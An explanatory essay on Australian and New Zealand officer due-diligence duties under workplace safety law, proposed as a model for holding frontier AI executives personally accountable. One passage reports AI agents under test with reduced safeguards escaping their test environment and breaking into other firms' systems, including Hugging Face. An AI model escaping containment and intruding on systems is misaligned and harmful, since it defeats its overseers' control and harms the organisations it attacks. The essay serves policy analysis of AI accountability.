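# Officer due-diligence duties as a model for holding frontier AI executives accountable

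## Robens-style safety law and the place of company leaders in it

In Australia and New Zealand, directors and chief executives have a personal legal duty to see that their companies keep people safe at work. The statutes call them officers, a term that also covers anyone else whose position gives them significant influence over the management of the business. Officers must exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to learn the hazards of the business, ensure that it has the money and staff to control them, and check that the controls work. In March 2026 a New Zealand court upheld the conviction of Anthony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, for failing to exercise due diligence.

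Whether a similar duty would suit the people who run the leading AI companies depends partly on the law around it, because an officer's task is to make sure that the company meets a safety duty of its own. That company duty goes back to a British committee of the early 1970s.

### What the Robens Committee found

In May 1970 Barbara Castle, the British employment secretary, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry, to review all the law on safety at work. Accidents at work were then killing about 1,000 people a year and injuring half a million, according to the Robens Committee's *Safety and Health at Work* (1972). Deaths in factories had fallen from 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the Committee could see no clear trend in work deaths during the 1960s, and it suspected that the traditional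 approach was no longer making work safer.

Before the Robens reforms, Britain wrote a separate safety rule for each danger, often after somebody had died from it. By 1972 it had nine groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. In England alone, seven inspectorates shared enforcement with local authorities. Regulations from 1902 on making felt hats were still in force, yet about five million people worked in hospitals, schools, airports and other places that no safety statute covered.

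The Committee was less concerned with the law's untidiness than with how few accidents more regulation could prevent. In a 1966 survey it cited, factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents. They could attribute only 50 to a clear breach of regulations. They thought more regulations would not have helped, since most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

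The Committee blamed apathy, and it said the law made this worse because employers faced with so many detailed rules had learned to treat safety as the inspector's business. It wrote that the main responsibility "lies with those who create the risks and those who work with them". It wanted one Act setting out general duties, with fewer regulations under it and more reliance on codes of practice. It also wanted a single national authority whose inspectors could order improvements or stop dangerous work without first going to court. Statutes that follow this plan are called Robens-style law. They set general goals for whoever creates a risk instead of detailed rules.

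The Committee said a lot about company boards, most of it advice on management. It reasoned that if directors showed no interest in safety, the supervisors below them wouldn't either. It said one director should oversee safety, as another might oversee production, with a line of responsibility "running up to an accountable individual at the very top". It also said companies should have to publish their accident figures in the directors' annual report, because having to explain the figures would get the chairman's attention.

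The Committee was much less enthusiastic about punishment. Factory inspectors had made some 300,000 visits in 1970 and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine under the Factories Act was £40. The Committee wanted maximum fines to be much higher but fines to be imposed far less often. It thought that most breaches came from carelessness or inefficiency and that few were clearly one person's fault, so prosecutors should keep to flagrant, wilful or reckless cases. For directors, it asked only that the new law spell out "very clearly" that they could be prosecuted as well as their companies.

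### The 1974 Act and "reasonably practicable"

Parliament adopted most of this two years later. Under section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 protects people who are not employees, such as contractors and the public. Breaching either duty is a crime under section 33, even if nobody gets hurt. Australian and New Zealand lawyers call the equivalent duty in their own statutes the primary duty.

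In *Reflections on Robens*, Kevin Myers (2022), a former official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, traces what became of each recommendation. He explains that section 2 of the Act made the duty of care that judges had developed in civil cases part of the criminal law. Employers had to put their safety policy in writing. The regulator gained the power to issue approved codes of practice, which set out how to meet a general duty for a particular risk and which courts can treat as evidence of what the duty required. The Committee could think of few measures more likely to engage a board than its proposal on safety information in annual reports. The Act included a power to make companies publish such information, but ministers never used it and Parliament repealed it in 1985.

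How much the general duties require depends on what is "reasonably practicable". The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). HSE notes that the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to make a mine roof safe. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

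This standard is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a precaution is worth taking when its benefits exceed its costs. An employer must take a precaution even when its costs somewhat exceed its benefits, and may refuse only when the costs are far out of proportion to the benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, adds that the larger the risk, the more disproportionate the costs must be before an employer may refuse.

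If a café's back stairs get wet, the owner has to provide non-slip strips and a mop, because they cost very little compared with the risk of a broken hip. A lift that kept everyone off the stairs would prevent only a few more falls at enormous cost, so the owner does not have to install one.

Inspectors usually compare what a business does with recognised good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, unions and specialists. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, and then the employer and the inspector have to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

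In British law, section 40 of the Act also puts the burden of proof on the accused, so a company has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. A training slide in *Right result, wrong process* (2025), from the British pipeline operators' association UKOPA, introduces section 40 with the words "Guilty until proven innocent".

### From the company to its leaders

All these duties fall on the business. Legislators have tried three rules for holding the people who run it liable, and the rules differ mainly in what a prosecutor has to prove.

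Under section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, when a company commits a safety offence, a director, manager or similar officer is also guilty if the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or is attributable to their neglect. Only consent and connivance imply that the person knew, and the Health and Safety Executive's *Legal responsibilities of employers* warns that directors cannot escape liability for neglect by organising the business so that bad news never reaches them. A court can fine or imprison a convicted director, and can also disqualify them from running companies.

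Section 37 works best when the leader was close to the event. The British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock* describes a nursery manager whom a court fined £2,000 in October 2022 after a toddler died. She was responsible for overseeing health and safety at the nursery, and the court attributed the death to her neglect. In a large company, the prosecutor has to trace the offence up through several layers of managers, each of whom had some part in it. Section 37 also applies only once the company has committed an offence, and it doesn't list what directors should do day to day.

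New South Wales dealt with leaders' distance from the offence by presuming them guilty. Under section 26 of its former safety Act, when a company committed an offence, each director and everyone "concerned in the management" was treated as having committed it too, unless they proved either that they were in no position to influence the company's conduct or that they had used "all due diligence" to prevent the offence.

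The Australian law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley recounts how this worked in the 2006 case of David Ritchie. Ritchie lived in New Zealand and ran the Owens Group, which had 30 companies and about 1,600 staff worldwide. He was also a director of an Australian subsidiary, where an explosion killed a yard manager cleaning a tank with a combustible solvent. Ritchie said he spent about a day a month on the Australian operations and relied on his divisional managers.

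The court rejected both defences. It held that a director could influence safety at the yard by virtue of being a director, and that being busy elsewhere was no excuse. Ritchie could have learned how hazardous the work was, insisted on proper safety audits and checked that the subsidiary employed people who understood safety. These were sensible steps, but under the old Act a director first learned of them as a defendant, after a death, and bore the burden of proof.

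Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act of 2011, which most of the country has since adopted, reversed the earlier rule, under which due diligence was a defence. An officer now has a duty from the start to exercise due diligence so that the company meets its own duties, and the prosecution must prove that the officer failed to do so. The duty also applies to a narrower group than before. Colin Biggers & Paisley read it as aimed at directors, company secretaries, chief executives and finance chiefs, and not at middle managers.

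The duty is more demanding for the officers it covers than the change in the burden of proof might suggest. Officers could previously plead that they had no influence over the matter, but on the firm's reading, those without influence must now acquire it. The firm also thinks the new duty effectively embodies the reasoning in Ritchie's case, though Gibson's lawyers argued on appeal that cases from the reverse-burden era were the wrong guide.

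### Pike River and the New Zealand reform

New Zealand adopted the same model after an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in November 2010. The government set up a Royal Commission into the disaster and later a taskforce on workplace safety. Both concluded that New Zealand protected its workers worse than comparable countries did, as Justice Gault (2026) recalls in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, the judgment on the Ports of Auckland appeal.

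The Royal Commission singled out section 56 of the Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992, under which an officer was guilty of the company's offence only if they had directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in the failure. The Commission judged the section unsuitable for making the people who govern a company help build and maintain a safety management system.

Every verb on the list describes involvement in a particular failure, and most imply that the officer knew about it. Unlike section 37, the list does not include neglect. A board that never asked about methane was therefore legally safer than one that asked, heard a worrying answer and let the work continue.

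The taskforce recommended the Australian model, including the positive duty on officers, and Parliament enacted it in the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. Gault quotes the parliamentary debates to show that legislators wanted a law under which directors and others in governance roles "must be proactive".

### Too much trust in business?

The Robens report had admirers from the start. Lord Avebury, opening a House of Lords debate on it (*Safety and Health at Work*), thought it should signal the greatest revolution in workers' safety law since 1833. Its critics thought it was naive about employers.

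*Accidents and Apathy* (2015), by the public health historian Christopher Sirrs, reviews the dispute. It reports that in 1973 the writer Patrick Kinnersly attacked the Committee's assumption that employers and workers share an interest in preventing accidents as "a dangerous myth". The legal scholar Robert Baldwin later found the Committee's view of rules and enforcement almost naively optimistic. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte made what seems the more damaging argument, that self-regulation needs employers, unions and the regulator each to do their part, so it can fail if a government cuts the inspectors' budget.

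Sirrs replies that the critics ignore the Committee's historical context. British factory inspectors had preferred persuasion to prosecution since the nineteenth century. Their chief wrote in 1970 that the country could no more station an inspector at every factory than make every fifth car a police car. The Committee also blamed management at least as much as careless workers.

This is a persuasive account of why self-regulation looked sensible in 1972, but it does not show that self-regulation works when enforcement is thin. In its own report, the Committee accepted one case as strong evidence that detailed rules can work. Reported accidents at power presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after detailed regulations on the machines were introduced in 1965. Power presses are familiar machines that injure people in the same few ways, however, and the argument for general duties is stronger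 where hazards change faster than anyone can write rules for them.

The positive duty on officers fixes one weakness in the Robens design. The Committee needed boards to care about safety but could do little more than urge them to. A personal duty makes attention to safety compulsory, but someone still has to enforce it, so much of Tombs and Whyte's objection still applies.

The hazards of AI change quickly. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its safety framework is its published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards must follow. The framework loosely resembles the written safety policy that British employers have had to produce since 1974. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI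 was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of at least two firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had missed, from environments it had wrongly believed to be sealed. Slabe concludes that the public cannot go on relying on labs to police themselves, and proposes a new crime that would apply only to companies, with a defence for those that took reasonable precautions. But somebody senior at a lab decides how much to spend on containing a test and whether to ask for proof that the containment works. Workplace law in Australia and New Zealand already makes decisions of that kind a personal responsibility.

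## What the officer duty requires

Section 27 of Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025) and section 44 of New Zealand's *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015* set out the officer duty in almost the same words. If a business has a duty under the legislation, its officers must exercise due diligence to ensure that it complies. The Australian bill is a template for work health and safety (WHS) laws. Australia's federal government and every state and territory except Victoria have enacted it, with local changes. The New Zealand wording stays in force until April 2027, when an amendment takes effect.

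Both Acts call the business a "person conducting a business or undertaking" (PCBU). A PCBU is usually a company, but it can also be a charity or a government department.

### Who is an officer

New Zealand counts directors and others with significant influence over management as officers, but not a person who "merely advises or makes recommendations" to them. For example, a safety manager does not become an officer by writing a report that urges the company to replace its forklifts, while the chief executive who decides whether to buy new ones is already an officer.

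Australia takes its definition of an officer from company law. The definition covers directors, company secretaries, and people who take part in decisions affecting the whole business or a substantial part of it. It also covers people who can significantly affect the business's finances and people whose wishes the directors usually follow. According to Safe Work Australia's *The Health and Safety Duty of an Officer*, a single division can be a substantial part, depending on factors such as its share of revenue and staff and whether its work is central to the company.

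A senior job does not by itself make someone an officer. *Tooma's Annotated Work Health and Safety Act 2011* describes the first case to apply this definition under the new safety law, *McKie v Al-Hassani* (2015). After a fatal accident involving a truck and an overhead wire, prosecutors charged a project manager at a small family road-building firm. He ranked near the top of the firm, but he prepared tenders without signing them off and could not hire people or commit the firm's money. The magistrate held that the prosecution had proved only an operational role, so he was not an officer.

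Calling oneself an adviser does not always avoid the duty either. Tooma also discusses the litigation over James Hardie, which had set up an underfunded compensation fund for asbestos victims. Its general counsel, who was also joint company secretary, argued that he had worked on the plan only as a lawyer. The New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected this argument because he was the second or third most senior executive, belonged to the team proposing the plan, and had to approve significant announcements. The case concerned company law, but the same definition of an officer now applies in safety law.

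The court added that a person can participate in a decision while arguing against it, though their dissent "is likely to mean that he or she is not in breach". A senior adviser who objects to a dangerous plan may therefore be an officer without having breached the duty.

The definition can also cover a director of another company in the same corporate group. In a case that followed the collapse of the insurer HIH, a court treated a non-executive director of the parent company as an officer of its subsidiary because he took part in the subsidiary's main investment decisions through his seat on the parent's board and investment committee.

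Volunteer officers in both countries owe the duty but commit no offence by breaching it. The same is true of elected councillors and school board members in New Zealand.

### The reasonable officer test

Section 44(2) of New Zealand's Act requires officers to show the "care, diligence, and skill that a reasonable officer would exercise" in their circumstances, given the nature of the business and their position and responsibilities.

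Section 27 of the Australian Act has no such sentence, but *The work health and safety duty of an officer*, guidance from the regulator SafeWork NSW, suggests asking what a reasonable officer with the same position and degree of control could have done. It draws on *SafeWork NSW v Hetherington* (2019), where the court held that the steps an officer must take depend partly on their place in the company. Guidance does not bind a court as a statute does, but Gault relied on *Hetherington* when he interpreted the New Zealand duty, which suggests that the difference in drafting matters little.

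The test is objective, so an officer who tried hard can still fail it if a careful officer in the same job would have done more. SafeWork NSW expects more from officers with more influence, and from those whose businesses are hazardous or changing quickly. It also expects more once there are warning signs, such as a run of near misses or a bad audit. Ignorance does not lower the standard, because a court considers what the officer ought to have known as well as what they did know.

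### The six steps

Both Acts then list six things officers must take reasonable steps to do. Suppose a chief executive runs a warehouse company where forklifts and people on foot share the aisles.

She must learn about workplace safety and keep her knowledge up to date. Safe Work Australia's examples are the law, industry standards and the approved codes of practice that apply to the business. She could read the codes that apply to warehouses and have her safety manager brief her whenever they change. A one-day course taken when she started the job eight years ago would not be enough.

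She must understand what the business does and, in general terms, how it could hurt people. She does not have to know every machine, and she can take expert advice. A good start would be to walk the floor during the busiest loading hours and ask drivers where they have nearly hit someone. Reading only the monthly injury rate would not be enough, since the rate can be zero in a warehouse where people jump out of the way of forklifts every day. The law firm Buddle Findlay goes further in *Are you an officer* and advises that officers must visit their work sites frequently and cannot leave this to managers. Neither Act mentions site visits, so that is the firm's view of what reasonable steps involve.

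The next step requires the company to have resources and processes for controlling risk, and to use them. The chief executive would satisfy this by paying for steel barriers between the aisles and the walkways, and closing the aisles while workers install them. Announcing a speed limit would not be enough if she kept loading targets that drivers can meet only by speeding. Gibson's conviction rested partly on this step. The trial judge found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the port had a clearly documented and effectively implemented exclusion zone around working cranes, meaning an area that people must keep out of.

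The officer must also make sure the company has a way to receive information about incidents and hazards, consider it and respond in good time. One way is to send every near-miss report to a manager who has the authority to stop work and a deadline for replying. Collecting reports in a spreadsheet that nobody reads would not meet the duty.

The fifth step is to have a process for complying with the law, including the parts that do not control a hazard directly. The Australian Act's examples include reporting serious incidents to the regulator, consulting workers and training them. Leaving compliance for the company's lawyers to deal with after an accident does not meet this requirement. The chief executive could put a named person in charge of each legal duty and make sure that every shift has somebody who knows when to call the regulator.

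Finally, she must verify that the company has provided the resources and processes in the previous three steps and that people use them. Safe Work Australia says this calls for active checking, such as inspections or audits. She could send an auditor to watch the night shift unannounced and compare it with the written procedure, and make sure that someone fixes any problems the auditor finds. A warehouse manager's assurance that the barriers are "all in place" would not count as verification, nor would signed checklists that nobody had compared with the warehouse floor.

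This was the other step on which the court convicted Gibson. Gault records that the trial judge held that a chief executive in Gibson's position had to ensure that the information reaching him reflected work as done, meaning what people in the business actually do rather than what its written procedures say.

According to an article in SafetyNews, a New Zealand trade publication, the duty does not allow an officer to arrange insurance, put policies in place and then "sit on his or her hands", nor does it allow a board to simply leave these tasks to the chief executive.

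Even an officer who takes all six steps may not have done enough, because both Acts say that due diligence "includes" them. Comcare, the federal workplace safety regulator, makes this point in its *Regulatory guide*. Safe Work Australia gives the example of an officer who knows that a contractor has serious safety problems and does nothing to have them addressed. It also recommends keeping a written register of major decisions, with the reasons for each and the names of those who took part. This register would help a court identify the officers and see what they did.

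### How the officer's duty differs from the company's

The company must ensure people's safety so far as is reasonably practicable. The officer has the less demanding duty of taking reasonable steps to ensure that the company does so. Gault quotes *Hetherington* on the difference. An officer needs a system that secures compliance and enough supervision to see that people follow it, but does not have to ensure the safety of workers or take every reasonably practicable measure to make the company comply. Gault adds that this is still a high standard.

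The difference between an officer's duty and the company's matters because a company can be liable for what any of its staff do, even a single order. Ports of Auckland pleaded guilty to one charge on that basis, after a supervisor let two men work close to an operating crane one night and a falling container killed one of them. The charge against Gibson, its chief executive, concerned his own alleged failures over fifteen months to deal with exclusion zones and checking, not the supervisor's order. The trial judge said that a company can breach its duty even if an officer has done everything that could reasonably be expected.

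Both Acts forbid an officer from transferring the duty to someone else. Where several people share a duty, each must meet it as far as they can influence and control the matter. If an agreement purports to take away an officer's control, the officer must still do whatever they could have done without it. Without these rules, a board could sign its duty over to a safety manager who had no budget and no power to stop work.

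SafeWork NSW says officers may delegate tasks but not the duty. The warehouse chief executive can appoint someone to run the audits, but if the audits never happen, a court will ask what she did to check that they were being done.

Both Acts also let a court convict an officer whether or not it convicts the company. Safe Work Australia goes further and says that prosecutors need not tie the officer's failure to any breach by the company. The elements of the offence that both sides accepted in Gibson's case support this reading, because they required the port company to have a duty but not to have broken it.

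Because the officer's duty is separate from the company's, a director who never checks anything has breached it even if conscientious staff keep the company within the law. The company's breach is still useful evidence against an officer. The trial judge in Gibson's case started from the port company's breach and found that Gibson's failure had made such a breach materially more likely.

### Offences and penalties

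Australia and New Zealand each have three offences. Australians call them Categories 1, 2 and 3, and New Zealand sets them out in sections 47, 48 and 49. The table gives the highest fine an officer can face for each. All but one of the Australian figures come from Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026).

| What the prosecution must prove | Federal | New South Wales | Queensland, South Australia, Tasmania, Northern Territory | New Zealand |
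|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top offence:** without reasonable excuse, the officer exposed someone to a risk of death or serious harm, and was reckless or (in Australia) grossly negligent | about A$3.54 million | A$2.41 million | A$600,000 | NZ$600,000 |
| **Middle offence:** the officer breached the duty, and the breach exposed someone to a risk of death or serious harm | A$494,000 | A$465,000 | A$300,000 | NZ$300,000 |
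| **Bottom offence:** the officer breached the duty | A$165,000 | A$156,000 | A$100,000 | NZ$100,000 |

The exception is the federal maximum for the top offence. Safe Work Australia lists A$3,407,000, but that figure expired at the end of June 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Comcare's *Increased WHS Act monetary penalties for 2026–27* (2026) reports a 4% rise, which brings the maximum to about A$3.54 million. The federal Act mostly covers government bodies and certain licensed companies, so most Australian executives face the state figures. Western Australia's maximums are a little above Queensland's, and the Australian Capital Territory's are closer to the federal ones.

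An officer's maximum fine is about twice an ordinary worker's and about a fifth of the company's. Only the most serious breach of the duty carries a prison term, with a maximum of ten years under the model Act, fifteen under Australia's federal Act and five in New Zealand. Industrial manslaughter is a separate, graver offence in Australia. New Zealand and most of Australia forbid insurance against the fines.

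The warehouse chief executive could commit any of the three offences. If she never sets up a way to learn about incidents, she has breached her duty, which is enough for the bottom offence. If her failure to check the barriers leaves people walking among moving forklifts, she has committed the middle offence. To be guilty of the top offence through recklessness, she would have to do something like keep the loading going after a manager told her that the barriers were gone and a forklift had nearly killed someone.

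An officer who was grossly careless but never noticed the danger could go to prison under the Australian model. In New Zealand, the most serious offence requires recklessness, so the same officer would face the middle offence and a fine.

The middle offence does not require anyone to be hurt. Comcare says that actual harm is not an element of it, or of the top offence in federal law, though Western Australia's top offence requires a death or serious injury. The charge against Gibson followed a man's death, but the prosecution had to prove that Gibson's failure had exposed the port's stevedores to the risk of falling objects, not that it had caused the death. A regulator could in principle bring the same charge after an inspection, before any accident.

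The maximum penalty is lower where the company's duty is administrative. In New Zealand, an officer who fails to take reasonable steps to ensure the company reports a death to the regulator can be fined up to NZ$10,000, the same maximum as for an individual who breaks the reporting rule itself.

Under section 54 of New Zealand's Act, the prosecution does not have to prove intent for the middle and bottom offences. The trial judge in Gibson's case classed them as strict liability offences, which do not require proof of recklessness either. In Australia, the model Act lets each jurisdiction specify where strict liability applies. Comcare lists negligence and recklessness as elements of the top offence only.

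The officer's duty is to take care, so even though liability is strict, an officer is not guilty just because something goes wrong. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer did less than a reasonable officer would have done. The trial judge was not sure that Gibson had fallen short of this standard on one allegation, about how the port coordinated its lashers (the workers who secure containers) and crane operators during the pandemic, and did not find against him on it.

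## The limits of the duty: relying on others, and governing versus managing

Gault recounts that Ports of Auckland had a ten-person safety team, outside auditors and a board that also served as its most senior safety committee. The court still convicted its chief executive, so an officer cannot meet the duty simply by employing specialists. But nobody can run a large company without relying on other people, and the law allows for that.

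### When an officer may rely on other people

In a large company, employees run most of the safety processes that an officer has to ensure. The officer may leave that work to them but must still verify it. How much checking is enough depends largely on what the officer has already heard.

Suppose the warehouse chief executive hires an experienced safety manager, gives him a budget and the authority to stop work, and pays an outside auditor to watch the night shift. The auditor overlooks a blind corner, and a forklift later hits someone there. The company may well be guilty, but a reasonable chief executive in her place would probably have done the same. Her position would be much weaker if two audits had reported missing barriers and she had accepted the manager's word that he had replaced them.

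Prosecutors no longer have the reversed burden of proof that helped them against David Ritchie, and they do not always succeed. In 2024, courts acquitted officers in *SafeWork NSW v Doble* (New South Wales) and *Guilfoyle v Walshaw* (Queensland).

New Zealand's best-known failed prosecution of directors followed the eruption of Whakaari/White Island in December 2019, which killed 22 people, most of them tourists. WorkSafe, the main safety regulator, charged Whakaari Management, which licensed tours of the volcano, and the company's three directors, the brothers Andrew, James and Peter Buttle. In September 2023, at the end of the prosecution's case, the trial judge dismissed the charges against the brothers, which counts as an acquittal in New Zealand. WorkSafe had presented too little evidence of what each brother had done or failed to do as a director, and the judge would not infer their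 individual conduct from the company's alleged failings.

Each officer owes the duty independently, according to the law firm Russell McVeagh's *Updated guidance on health and safety governance*. A prosecutor therefore cannot convict a director just by proving that the company was unsafe.

If a board of three votes two to one against commissioning a risk assessment, the company has failed to assess the risk, but the director who argued for the assessment may have done everything a reasonable director could. Without minutes, emails or testimony, a court cannot tell which director that was.

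Gibson's prosecutors avoided this difficulty by focusing on one hazard, falling containers, and on what he personally had failed to do about it. The cases depend less on how much an officer delegated than on whether the prosecution can show what the officer knew and what a careful person in the same job would have done next.

In February 2025 the High Court overturned Whakaari Management's own conviction. It held that the company had let tour operators onto the island but had not managed or controlled the workplace there. A different result could have discouraged owners from asking about safety, by making those who took an interest in it responsible for it.

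The officer duty largely removes that incentive for directors and chief executives, because failing to ask can itself be a breach. The incentive may remain for people who are close to the legal definition of an officer, such as a senior adviser who could take on the duty by getting more involved and gaining influence over management.

### Does the duty stop at governance?

Governance roughly means setting a company's direction, choosing its chief executive, allocating money and checking results. Management means running the business day to day. Most outside directors only govern and most supervisors only manage, but a chief executive does both, and the owner of a small firm may also operate the machinery.

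*Sarginson v Civil Aviation Authority* (2020) arose from the prosecution of a helicopter pilot involved in a fatal crash. According to the law firm Hesketh Henry's *The High Court clarifies the liability of ‘officers’* (2021), the High Court held that an officer's due diligence is not limited to governance, and that its extent depends on the nature of the business and the officer's role in it.

This is a natural reading of the reasonable officer test in section 44(2). In a small aviation company, for instance, the director who decides when pilots should refuse to fly may also be the pilot. A sharp line between governing and managing would let that director describe almost any bad decision as operational.

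Without a line between governing and managing, a director of a large company cannot tell from the statute how far into the detail of the work to go. The law firm DLA Piper's *New health and safety compliance rules for officers* describes significant anxiety among board members of large organisations after Gibson's conviction, especially about the trial court's remarks on the tension between the Act's purpose and the role of officers in big hierarchies.

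Their anxiety was somewhat greater than the case warranted, since Maritime New Zealand, the port regulator, had prosecuted a chief executive over how he did his own job. But it shaped the government's response. Brooke van Velden, the workplace relations minister, announced in 2025 that the law would leave day-to-day risks to managers so that boards could focus on governance and strategic oversight. In a statement carried by Scoop, she argued that this distinction would make safety governance more effective.

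The *Regulatory Impact Statement* by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) lists six options for drawing the line between governing and managing. The mildest are to clarify the six steps, or to issue guidance or a code of practice on who is an officer and what the duty involves. Another would exempt officers from any liability for management actions.

The other three would have changed who owes the duty, and none of them reached the bill:

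- Chief executives would not be officers if most of the board worked outside the company.
- Only directors who did not also work for the company would owe the duty.
- Executives would owe a management duty of their own, different from the governance duty.

Either of the first two would have released many chief executives from the officer duty, although they usually control the budget and hear about problems before the board does. A separate executive duty looks like the most useful of the discarded ideas. It would have given directors the distinction they wanted without exempting the people who run the company, though Parliament would have had to define what that duty required.

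### What the 2026 Act changes for officers

Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act on 1 July 2026, according to WorkSafe's *Understanding the changes to health and safety law*, and most of it takes effect on 1 April 2027.

Published accounts disagree about the date of Royal Assent. New Zealand Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* (2026), the official page on the bill's progress, gives 8 July and is probably the best guide. The law firm Simpson Grierson and DLA Piper's *New Zealand enacts significant health and safety reforms* both give 9 July. myosh's *New Zealand amends Health and Safety at Work Act*, an abridged WorkSafe announcement, gives 13 July.

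The new wording for officers is in clause 21 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill*, in the version ministers introduced in February. A select committee then recommended many amendments, but the *Summary of the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill Select Committee*, from the safety training body Site Safe, lists none to this clause. WorkSafe's description of the final Act also matches the clause.

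The bill makes the list of due diligence steps exhaustive by changing "includes" in the 2015 Act to "means". According to the government's explanatory note, this reinforces the idea that the duty concerns governance only.

The closed list makes less difference than it might seem to, because its steps are so broad. The bill keeps almost the same wording for the two steps that Gibson was convicted of failing to take. It also does not change section 44(2), so courts will still judge officers by their position and responsibilities, as the High Court did in *Sarginson*. A prosecutor could probably bring much the same charge against a chief executive in 2027.

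The bill narrows one part of what officers have to know and expands another. It requires them to keep up with safety matters only as these relate to their own business, not with workplace safety in general. But it also requires them to keep their understanding of the company's operations and hazards up to date, whereas New Zealand's 2015 Act requires them only "to gain an understanding" of these. Under the bill, a director who learned how a warehouse worked before it brought in automated forklifts would have to learn how it works with them.

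The clause on people with two roles could matter more. If an officer is also a worker with a "separate or additional role", the officer duty covers only what they do as an officer. Their other work falls under section 45, which requires workers to take reasonable care and follow reasonable safety instructions.

The director of a small building firm might also dig trenches. He fails in his duty as an officer if he refuses to pay for trench supports, but probably in his duty as a worker if the firm owns the supports and he climbs into a trench with a colleague without putting them up. The distinction affects his maximum fine, which is half as large for a worker as for an officer.

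A chief executive's job is harder to divide into governing and managing. The explanatory note names chief executives among the people whose position was ambiguous, but most of them have only one job, and they are officers precisely because they influence management. A chief executive who reads an audit showing that crews ignore an exclusion zone, and does nothing, could be failing either to govern or to manage. The defence would say that enforcing the zone was an operational task for somebody else. The prosecution would reply that the law still requires officers to verify that the company uses its safety processes. The wording seems to favour the prosecution, though no court has yet ruled on the question.

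WorkSafe evidently still regards chief executives as officers. Its October announcement, *Second set of HSWA guidance now available* (2026), names them alongside directors and partners and describes their responsibilities as governance "rather than a day-to-day focus". If an AI law copied the New Zealand wording, a lab's chief executive who personally approved a model's release could have the same argument about which role they were in.

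The reduction in duties is clearer for officers of small businesses. A business with fewer than 20 workers will have to meet its main safety duties only for critical risks, and its officers' due diligence on those duties will be limited to the same risks. According to the law firm Anderson Lloyd's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act 2026* (2026), 97% of New Zealand businesses are in this category, and they employ 27% of workers.

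A critical risk is one linked to a listed hazard, such as asbestos or mining, or one likely to cause death or another serious outcome. On the committee's advice, Parliament clarified that "likely" refers to what would happen if something went wrong, not to the chance that it would go wrong. A rare event that would probably kill someone therefore counts as critical.

Larger companies must still manage all their risks but give priority to the critical ones. Under the bill, this includes dealing with critical risks first, reviewing the controls on them more often and spending a larger share of the safety budget on them. Failing to prioritise this way is not an offence in itself, but a board can still use the definition to ask concrete questions about a budget.

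### The safe harbour for codes of practice

The Act also raises the status of approved codes of practice. Until now, following a code has only been evidence that a company met its duty. Under the new rule, anyone who follows an approved code on a particular risk has met their duty for that risk. WorkSafe's *Changes to the health and safety law* adds that regulators cannot then take enforcement action on the matter, a kind of protection lawyers call a safe harbour. Companies may still ignore the code and show that they complied in another way.

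Unions, employers' groups and others, as well as the regulator, will be able to draft codes. The regulator checks each draft for technical accuracy and consistency with the legal duty, and the minister decides whether to approve it.

At first, the protection applies to only two of the existing codes, on handling cargo at ports and on forestry. The rest will need a fresh review and approval, because their drafters did not write them with a safe harbour in mind. The start date is not entirely clear. The committee wanted the protection to start the day after Royal Assent, and Simpson Grierson reports that it did, but WorkSafe's guidance gives 1 April 2027.

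The port code dates from June 2024, nearly four years after the death at Ports of Auckland. A port that follows it now has a strong defence if charged over a risk the code covers. Its chief executive's position is less certain, because the bill protects people who follow a code that "relates to the person" as well as to the risk, and instructions for working near cranes do not necessarily cover how a chief executive should check that crews follow them. An officer who never checked anything might still have breached the separate officer duty, although a prosecutor would have little reason to pursue it.

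This may be why the Institute of Directors, which represents company directors, used its submission to the committee, *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* (2026), to ask for a code on governance itself. Such a code could set out what directors should ask for and how often they should check, and those who followed it could stop worrying about whether they had done enough.

Safety professionals were less keen on safe harbours. The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management (NZISM) told the committee that codes should keep their existing legal status. A good argument for this is that a code records what its drafters knew when they wrote it, and a company may later discover a hazard that the code handles badly. Under the old rule, the company had to act on what it had learned. A safe harbour weakens that obligation unless somebody revises the code quickly, and New Zealand has a poor record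 on this. According to the government's explanatory note, regulators have developed relatively few codes since 2015, and most existing codes came from the previous Act.

The problem would be worse in AI, where a code on testing models could be out of date within months. Lawmakers who wanted to offer AI companies a safe harbour would need a way to withdraw it once the code no longer matched the known risks.

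### The dispute over the reform

The government justified the reform mostly as a way to increase certainty. In its explanatory note, it says that broad duties had led to confusion and overcompliance, and that the extent of the officer duty was ambiguous for anyone with a second role. RNZ (2026), the public broadcaster, quotes van Velden as saying the changes would make businesses easier to run by "increasing certainty and removing fear". The experts in RNZ's report warned that the reform would not make workers safer and could add to the confusion.

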